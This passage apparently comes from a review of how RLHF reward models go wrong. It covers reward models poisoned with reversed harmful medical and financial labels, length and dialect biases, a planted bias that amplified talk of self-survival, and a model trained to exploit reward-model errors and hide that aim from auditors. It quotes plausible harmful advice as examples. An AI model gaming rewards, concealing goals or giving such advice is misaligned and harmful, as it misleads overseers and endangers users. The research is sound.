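Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested a much more extreme case, in which every label is wrong. They started with two strong, publicly available Skywork reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3, both trained on 26 million preference pairs. They then trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as preferred.

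Researchers wanted to know whether reward models show emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas too. Other researchers had already found this in language models, for example in ones trained to write insecure code. Developers often download reward models from public sites, so an attacker could publish an altered one.

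The harmful answers were meant to sound sensible. In one medical pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which happened during a fever. Both answers say the fever probably caused it. The good answer tells the parent to have the child seen that day to rule out something more serious, such as meningitis. The harmful one says an emergency visit or after-hours call is usually unnecessary unless the seizure recurs or lasts more than five minutes.

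In a financial pair, a 27-year-old owes $11,000 on a credit card at 22% interest, and their new employer will match retirement contributions of up to 6%. The harmful answer advises paying off the card first, on the grounds that a month's interest usually costs more than a year's matching contributions would bring in. In fact, the interest is about $200 a month, and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year. An evaluator who didn't do the arithmetic could easily accept the claim.

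Puri and Prakash tried to rule out simpler explanations. The two answers in each pair had similar lengths and similar amounts of hedging. The users stated no opinion or plan, so the reward models could not favour an answer for agreeing with them. Some harmful answers recommended a dangerous action, while others discouraged a necessary one. A different AI model wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward models could not succeed by recognising the first model's style.

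As a control, the researchers trained further copies on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher after training. Before training, it never did so in any field.

| Field of the test questions | Trained on politeness (control) | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
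|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Home and DIY safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

The paper also gives the last figure as 95.5%, but the results for the eight fields average 97.6%. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly, preferring harm in 91.5% of pairs after medical training, 95.7% after financial training and 7.3% in the control.

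The preference for harmful answers spread less to questions unlike those in training. The researchers also built 800 pairs around eight open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of these pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.5% before this training. For the Qwen-based model, the figures after medical and financial training were 23.7% and 51.0%.

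The results varied widely between questions. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs about a problem with a husband and 68% of those about making money quickly, but in only 3% of those about historical figures. The model seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harmful answers in general.

### Comparison with language models

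Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same pairs. They used two methods, imitation of the harmful answers and direct preference optimisation, which uses both answers in each pair. They then checked which answer each language model assigned a higher probability per token.

| Underlying model and field of training | Language model before training | After imitation | After direct preference optimisation | Reward model |
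|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of training than language models. The difference is large, but the two measures are not equivalent. Training directly adjusts a reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation instead adjusts how far each answer's probability has moved from its starting value, so a language model can learn the harmful preference and still assign the sound answer a higher probability. Measuring that change in probability would have made the comparison fairer.

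After imitation training, 1.2–8% of the language models' responses to the open-ended questions were misaligned, while direct preference optimisation produced no misaligned responses in 800. A model can therefore learn to assign higher probability to harmful answers without often writing them.

### How the preference reverses inside the reward model

A reward model converts a request and answer into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow h in a space with thousands of dimensions. It then compares h with a fixed arrow w, the reward direction:

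r = |w| · |h| · cos α

Here |w| and |h| are the arrows' lengths and α is the angle between them. The lengths hardly differed between sound and harmful answers, so the score depended almost entirely on the angle. The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. The table shows the average angles for the Llama-based model, calculated from the cosines that Puri and Prakash report.

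| Version of the model | Sound answers' angle | Harmful answers' angle | Sound answers' average lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Trained on politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

The change happened in two steps. Sound and harmful answers first became much more alike inside the model, which the researchers call compression. The angle between the two answers to the same question fell from 27.6° in the original model to about 4° after each of the three kinds of training. The harmful answers then turned slightly closer to the reward direction than the sound ones, by 1.1° after medical training and 1.4° after financial training. The reward direction barely moved.

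This order is visible in the models after 10 of the 63 training steps. By then, the difference between the two kinds of answer in their angle to the reward direction had already shrunk by 70% in the Llama-based model and 60% in the Qwen-based one. But the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs during medical training and 3% during financial training.

Politeness training caused just as much compression in the Llama-based model and even more in the Qwen-based one. Compression therefore doesn't require harmful labels, and compression alone doesn't reverse the preference. The second step, in which the preference reverses, occurred only in the models trained on harmful labels.

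It is less clear that the harmful content caused the second step. The original Llama-based model was almost indifferent to politeness, preferring the politer answer in 40% of pairs, but it strongly favoured sound advice. The harmful labels therefore reversed a strong preference, while the control labels added a new one. As a further control, training a model to reverse a strong but harmless preference, such as one for answers that stay on topic, could show whether this alone makes it favour harmful advice.

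The politeness control has other flaws. The politer answers were 29% longer than the others, hedged more and often left out specific information. The harmful answers in the test set also hedged more than the sound ones, which may explain part of the control's 9.5% preference for harmful answers. That figure rose to 19.4% when the researchers retrained all the Llama-based model's weights instead of a small added set. Medical training with harmful labels, done the same way, produced a 92.6% preference for harmful answers.

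Nobody has shown that compression must happen before preferences reverse. Direct preference optimisation made the Llama language model favour harmful answers while moving its internal representations of the two kinds of answer further apart. Puri and Prakash suggest training a reward model in a way that prevents compression, to see whether its preferences still reverse.

### Whether a benchmark would reveal the change

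Developers often choose reward models by their scores on public tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers.

The altered Llama-based models did only slightly worse on this test, with the overall score falling from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training. Both still scored higher than the original Qwen-based model (77.9). A developer choosing between them by overall score would therefore have picked a reward model that favours harmful advice, even though the Qwen-based model never favoured it on the same test pairs.

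The safety score fell further, by 11.0 points after medical training and 6.6 after financial training. A developer comparing it with the original model's score might have noticed the drop, but a score of 85 or 90 does not look alarming on its own. The safety questions test whether a reward model favours the right choice between refusing and complying when a request could lead to harm. A model should answer a question about a feverish child rather than refuse it, so a reward model can do well on this part of the test and still favour the wrong advice.

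The altered models' scores were also three to six times less spread out than the original's. The benchmark doesn't measure this because it checks only which answer scores highest. Politeness training also narrowed the spread, so monitoring it would not be enough to detect harmful training.

Malik and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient. Across 113 reward models, the overall score correlated strongly (0.87) with the results of best-of-16 selection, but it predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the performance of the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

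Benchmarks can also miss biases that nobody introduced on purpose. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models, including some language models trained with direct preference optimisation to act as their own reward models. It compared the results for 24 of them with their scores on the original RewardBench. Higher-scoring models were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant.

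An overall bias score can also look neutral when opposite biases nearly cancel out. One Skywork model, older than those that Puri and Prakash altered, preferred the sentence that went against a stereotype in 57% of pairs about race but only 36% of pairs about gender. Across all pairs, the figure was 49%.

The benchmark was more informative about other social judgements. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics, although this fell to 0.48 among the 13 dedicated reward models. The link with racial and religious stereotypes came mostly from differences between families of models, so a higher score within one family is a poor guide to bias.

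Puri and Prakash's test pairs exposed the altered models immediately. Building such a test requires someone who can tell sound advice from harmful advice in the relevant field. If the test's writers share the evaluators' blind spot, a reward model that has learned it will pass.

### How far this applies to real labels

Real evaluators get only some labels wrong. Lay people with the error rates in Denecke and Gabarron's survey would prefer the accurate answer about three times in four, and the reward model would learn to favour it. Wu's reward models also kept most of their original preferences when a random 30% of the labels were wrong.

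But an average error rate can hide a blind spot. The 4% of comparisons in which clinicians preferred the less safe answer could be scattered mistakes, or they could include one kind of question that clinicians nearly always get wrong. In the second case, the reward model could learn a reversed preference for that kind of question even though most of its training labels were right. Yue and Vance's twelve wrong verdicts about former capitals spread to similar questions in much the same way.

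Puri and Prakash did not test mixtures of right and wrong labels, such as 1,000 reversed pairs among many thousands of correct ones. Correct labels from other fields might well stop the harmful preference from spreading. The researchers repeated one version with 1,500 reversed pairs and got the same result, but did not try as few as 100. They also ran almost every version only once, on two models from the same developer, with questions and answers that AI models had written.

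They did not train a policy on the altered reward models either, so the harm to users is an inference. If every harmful answer scored 2.63 points above every sound one (the average lead after medical training), the exact solution for RLHF implies that a policy that initially gave harmful advice 20% of the time would give it 78% of the time at a pressure of 1. A policy that started at 0.1% would reach only 1.4% at that pressure, but 73% at a pressure of 3.

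A policy that almost never gives harmful advice may not produce enough of it during training for the reward to reinforce. Puri and Prakash cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and others that found this problem in open language models. Rewards made those models misaligned only after a short initial round of training on examples.

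## Length, style and other features that accompany quality

In most of the cases so far, evaluators missed or misjudged something that mattered. But a reward model can also learn to reward the wrong features when evaluators pick the better answer every time. Their labels record which answer was better but not why, so the model can reward anything that tends to accompany good answers, such as length, polish or a confident tone.

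### Correct labels that teach a preference for length

Suppose evaluators always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, because thorough answers need more words. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would have no use for length. Real reward models measure it imperfectly, so suppose this one's estimate of quality points to the better answer in 75% of pairs, whether or not that answer is longer. The best prediction then adds up the log-odds from both clues:

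score difference = ± ln(0.75/0.25) ± ln(0.8/0.2) = ± 1.10 ± 1.39

Each sign is plus if the clue favours the first answer and minus if it favours the second. Length has more weight than the estimate of quality, so when the two clues conflict, the longer answer scores 0.29 higher. This is the right prediction for these pairs, because the longer answer is better in 57% of such conflicts. A more capable reward model would still have the problem. If its estimate of quality were right 95% of the time, that clue would have a weight of 2.94, but length would still have a weight of 1.39.

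This does no harm until training changes the outputs. In the preference pairs, longer answers usually had more substance, but a policy can also lengthen an answer by padding it. Padding adds 1.39 to the score without improving the answer, so each unit of optimisation pressure multiplies the odds of the padded version by four. If the starting model pads 20% of its answers, the share rises to 50% at a pressure of 1 and 80% at a pressure of 2.

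If the better answer were longer in every pair, a reward for quality, a reward for length and any mixture of them would all predict the labels perfectly. Only pairs in which the better answer isn't longer can distinguish between these rewards. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such pairs from votes by Chatbot Arena users. In each pair, the user preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

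Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, estimated how much various features affected the scores from a small, open reward model after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text with the same other features, as the developers intended. Eloquence added 0.81 points, down from 1.40 before this training, so the evaluators' labels reduced the reward for eloquence without removing it.

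### Biases that persist in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four strong recent ones, including the Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

To separate length from correctness, they used school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with the same correct solution after a language model had expanded it to about 477 words. A reward model that prioritized correctness over length would choose the correct solution equally often in both tests. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution, and the last column gives the result after a correction the researchers developed.

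| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long | Correct solution long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model was no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for long answers rather than skill at mathematics. The newer models have the opposite bias and sometimes prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers chose training data to remove the preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected.

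All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models chose it over a confident wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Hedging is more appropriate when an answer is wrong, but the leading Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer above the confident version less than 1% of the time. The models' accuracy also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. The older model favoured the last option, and the newer ones tended to favour the first.

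Fein and colleagues found a weaker bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A policy whose usual phrasing matches a reward model's bias could therefore score slightly higher without writing better responses.

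Reward models can also treat a dialect as a sign of quality. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs, both in the original mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American Language (also known as African American English). Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average for the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one pair, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher in African American Language.

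All 17 models gave the translated answers lower scores on average. They also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language, so training on these scores would push a chatbot away from the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the preference datasets contain little African American Language. Not every speaker would want a chatbot to copy the dialect, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable. But the dialect should not make a reward model less accurate at identifying safe answers.

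The evidence on scores is less consistent for text that people wrote. On 2,365 such pairs, mostly social media posts, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language. These texts had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot answers, so they are a poor test of reward models. But speakers who checked one of the machine translation methods rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the translations' lower reward scores may reflect awkward text.

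### Subtracting a feature from the score

The correction in the table works inside the reward model, on the arrow h that represents a request and answer. Fein and colleagues average the arrows for answers that have a feature, such as extra length, and subtract the average for answers without it. They scale the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction p, and then remove the part of h that lies along p:

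h′ = h − (p·h)·p

The reward model computes its score from h′, so moving an answer along p no longer changes the score. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining.

The correction worked well for length and uncertainty. The drop in accuracy caused by hedging almost disappeared. The corrected models usually gave the confident version of a correct answer a higher score than the hedged version when they could identify that answer, and a lower score when they could not. The correction reduced the bias towards certain positions in some models but not others. With all the corrections applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

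The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. The researchers chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models scored the wrong answer higher 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but also did harm, such as making the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. That fits the earlier finding that much of the agreement in preference data is deserved. Fein and colleagues also expect simple corrections to fail for the writing styles of particular models, because style is closely tied to content.

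Most of these tests use questions with a known answer. The right length for a reply to an open-ended request is harder to judge, so it is also harder to tell whether a correction for length has gone too far.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Several of the same researchers later tested what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

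r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

They trained four policies for each of three values of λ and tested them on trivia questions, asking each policy to give an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
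| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policies trained with the largest penalty answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change trivia accuracy or stated confidence much, so the penalty was responsible.

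Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias moves optimisation pressure onto another feature. They attribute it to hedges taking up words. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for uncertainty.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not check whether the policies refused more questions, or whether the reward model rewarded confidence more in the new outputs. The 41% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one reward model and one starting model.

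### Why a correction can pass its audit and fail in training

Developers usually audit a correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the score no longer depends on length and that the reward model still ranks the answers well. But the policy learns from its own answers, in which length may correlate with different features.

A simple case shows how this matters. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and the features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers. By the exact solution for RLHF, training at pressure β moves the average of each feature by β times its covariance with the score. If developers remove a weight of g on length, the average of another feature in the trained policy's answers therefore changes by

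−β · g · Cov(length, other feature)

Suppose β is 2, g is 0.5, and the developers measure both features in standard deviations. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.3, removing the credit for length makes the trained policy 0.3 standard deviations more confident. If its longer answers tend to be more confident, with a covariance of +0.3, removing the credit makes the policy less confident by the same amount. An audit on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the change in confidence depends on the covariance among the starting model's answers.

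Lamparth and colleagues use such a case to prove a general result. They construct four starting models that give identical measurements on the audit set, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer. The correction improves the first model's quality without side effects. It also improves the second model's quality, but changes another irrelevant feature. The third model gains nothing or gets worse as pressure moves to another feature, and the fourth gets worse because the correction goes too far.

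*One Bias After Another* also re-tested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across answers to many different prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the link between length and score was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, the corrected models favoured longer answers instead, and the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 points. The paper's own method did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

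To rule out substitution, developers would have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and then measure both its true quality and the features they had not tried to change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported all of this.

### When the biased answers are also the better ones

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a case in which the policy itself links an unwanted feature to quality. They trained a language model to respond in two ways to requests containing the words "can you". About half the time it gave a helpful, safe answer that repeatedly mentioned AI, and the rest of the time it gave a poor or harmful answer that did not.

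GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers paired the best with the worst to make preference pairs. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 requests produced the same pattern (36% and 1.3%).

These choices were right, and they did not come from a preference for the word "AI". When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time.

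Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to almost 100%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was very weak (β = 1,000 in the notation used here), which may explain the extreme result. But best-of-N selection with N = 16, a much milder form of pressure, raised the share from 20% to 60%. It also amplified nine other biases, including claims that one sex is superior, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and an interest in the model's own survival.

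Best-of-16 raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better than the rest, but did not raise it when both kinds of answer were about equally good.

Using a different reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent ones, and all of them gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N selection still favoured answers that mentioned AI, because the good answers this policy produced were the ones that mentioned it. Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features either failed to stop the increase or slowed it but also made the gains in quality much smaller.

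Conversely, a biased reward model affected policies that had no such link. Training two ordinary language models with it raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. When the researchers mixed the biased pairs into ordinary preference data, the effect appeared once these pairs made up 5% of the total.

The researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether such strong links arise in normal training. But someone could use the method to plant a bias, and the evaluators' labels would show little sign of it.

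### The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes an accidental case in which its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A single mention could be charming, and no evaluation flagged a problem, but the habit grew with later models.

The company traced it to a personality called "Nerdy", which users could select and which told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The instruction to be playful explained part of this. OpenAI also compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with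 these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Creature metaphors were presumably one way to sound playful.

The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples strengthened the habit, since some of them mentioned goblins. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool.

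This account is better supported than OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the company measured how the suspected signal scored comparable outputs. But it did not report training the same model without the signal. It also did not explain whether the signal came from people's judgements, so the case shows how a reward can favour an incidental feature but not that evaluators caused that preference. The habit was also unusually easy to notice because it involved a distinctive word, whereas a similar preference for a slightly overconfident phrase would leave no such word to search for.

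### A policy that exploits errors it was never trained on

In each case above, a policy learned a particular feature that earned reward. A policy might instead learn a general rule, to do whatever reward models score highly. For the 2025 Anthropic study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave this way.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents, such as research abstracts and blog posts, which described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They removed any example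 response in which the model could have exploited one of the other five.

After this training, the model exploited the other five errors more often, and it also exploited new ones that it first encountered in its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which claimed that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model needlessly put part of its answer in a code block.

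In the dialogue about biased ratings, John Wentworth argues that training favours systems that aim at the ratings themselves. The study shows that a language model can learn this aim and apply it to errors that nobody rewarded it for exploiting. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the errors and rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would lead to this.

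The researchers also trained the model to hide its aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and they discovered the aim, helped by finding the documents about reward models' errors. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not discover it. The aim would probably have been harder to discover if the model had learned about the errors from scattered remarks in ordinary text.

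## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies fit

The eight cases have different causes, and researchers have tested some of them much more fully than others.

| Case | What evaluators missed or misjudged | Why | Did anyone train a reward model? | Did anyone measure harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Whether the hand held the object | Could not see it | Yes | Developers saw the trick but published no count |
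| Answers and programs | Errors in arguments and code | Could not judge them in the time allowed | Yes for reading; a rule set the reward for programs | Yes, people accepted more wrong outputs |
| Agreement with the user | Whether the user was right | Liked agreement, and sometimes could not judge the claim | Yes | Yes, but with chatbots instructed to agree |
| Shopping advice | Whether the product met the customer's need | Could not see it yet | Yes, on simulated customers' choices | Yes, including among 200 people |
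| Financial advisers | Whether the stocks suited the investor | Could not judge it, and liked the adviser's manner | No | Only as a weaker match with an expert's ranking |
| Funds and credit ratings | Rare, large losses | Could not see them, and sometimes could not judge them | No | Yes, in the collapse of highly rated securities |
| Medical and financial labels | Which advice was harmful | Lay people often cannot judge it | Yes, on labels that researchers had reversed | No, nobody trained a policy with it |
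| Length and style | Often nothing, since the labels could be right | The feature accompanied quality | Yes | Partly, mostly as a side effect of corrections |

Wherever researchers measured harm, they used something other than the evaluators' approval, such as an answer key, a delivered product or a bond that lost its rating.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a general explanation of what the cases share. They adapt a 1991 economic model of workers who neglect whatever their employer cannot measure. In their version, a policy divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities. It gives a quality of true importance w the weight

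λ·r + (1 − λ)·w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)·w if it does not

Here r is the credit the evaluation gives for the quality, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' real goal, drives the policy. Wang and Huang prove that such a policy puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out. It puts too much effort into the quality the evaluation overrates most, which is how they explain sycophancy and padding.

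Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best policy would divide its effort evenly. If the evaluation covers only one quality, with r = w and λ = 0.5, the policy spends 80% of its effort on that one, and total quality falls by 5%. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99%, and total quality falls by 23%. These losses are modest because one quality can make up for another in this model, which often isn't true in practice. For example, a clear and polite answer that wrongly tells a parent not to seek help after a child's seizure is worse than no answer.

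The cases also differ in whether training makes the flaw more common or only fails to remove it. If evaluators cannot tell good advice from bad, bad advice stays about as common as before. It becomes more common if it comes with something evaluators reward, as when a false claim about a television pleases the customer. A flaw can also become more common because evaluators like the flaw itself, as some like responses that agree with them.

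### How small a blind spot can be

A blind spot can be small because few outputs have the flaw or because evaluators lean only slightly towards it. By the exact solution for RLHF, a flaw that starts in a share p of outputs, with a reward gap of Δ, reaches half of them at a pressure of

β = ln((1 − p) / p) / Δ

| How often evaluators prefer the flawed answer | Pressure needed if the flaw starts at 20% of outputs | If it starts at 1% | If it starts at 0.1% |
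|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 11.5 | 38 | 57 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 11 | 17 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Halving the reward gap doubles the pressure needed for a flaw to spread, but making the flaw ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, raises it by only 50%. A rare flaw that evaluators strongly prefer can therefore spread more easily than a common one they slightly prefer.

These figures take the reward gap as given. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which its researchers presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, shows that a reward model can have a very large gap on rare outputs and still be accurate on average. The researchers measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on those data leads to a policy with regret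 below a chosen limit L. They prove that the data are unsafe if some policy meets two conditions:

- Its regret is at least L.
- Its outputs make up less than a share ε of the training data.

The reward model can then score everything else correctly but wrongly give that policy's outputs the top score, and this mistake hardly changes its average error.

Suppose 99.9% of a starting model's answers are sound, with a true score of 1, and 0.1% are harmful, with a true score of 0. A reward model scores the sound answers correctly but gives the harmful ones a 2. Its average error is only 0.002, and it ranks just 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs wrongly. Yet a policy that maximises only the reward model's score always gives a harmful answer, so its regret is 1. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, harmful answers rise from 0.1% to 13% at a pressure of 5 and to 96% at a pressure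 of 10.

The drift penalty discourages rare outputs but cannot guarantee safety. At a pressure of 1, a harmful answer that starts at one in a thousand needs to score 6.9 points above the sound ones to reach half of all outputs. One that starts at one in a million needs 13.8 points. This required error is twice as large but affects a thousandth as much of the data, so it adds far less to the average error. The researchers prove that standard RLHF is unsafe in this sense if every request has some bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold for language models, which can phrase a harmful answer in many unusual ways, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji.

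Collecting different data may not solve this either. If there are 1,000 harmful styles of answer that don't overlap, at least one will make up 0.1% or less of any dataset.

Other results in the paper give less reason to worry. If the training data give every possible output some probability, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy, but the required error depends on the rarest output and may be too small to achieve. The negative results, which cover the worst case, show that a badly wrong reward model can fit the data, not that training is likely to produce one. Deep learning usually does better than the worst case. The researchers call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

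These mistakes also differ from blind spots in that they can occur even if every evaluator is perfect, which affects the choice of remedy. Once the policy starts giving the harmful answer often, developers can collect new preference pairs from its outputs, and good evaluators will reject the answer, whereas evaluators with a blind spot would approve it again.

### Whether more evaluators help

Suppose evaluators judge independently and each picks the sound answer 70% of the time. A majority vote of nine picks it 90% of the time. But if each evaluator picks the flawed answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine picks it 73% of the time. Training on the majority's verdicts then produces a reward gap of 1.0 in favor of the flawed answer, compared with 0.41 from the individual labels. Voting therefore makes this blind spot worse, even when evaluators judge independently.

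Real evaluators' errors also tend to fall on the same items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely for every sentence, a majority vote of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time.

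AI judges' errors overlap even more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges based on the same model. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

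Evaluators who share working conditions may also make similar errors, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula to show how much information this costs. If N evaluators work in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group, they provide as much information as

N / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent evaluators. For their 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts this number from 48 to 25. The average lean in the labels stays the same.

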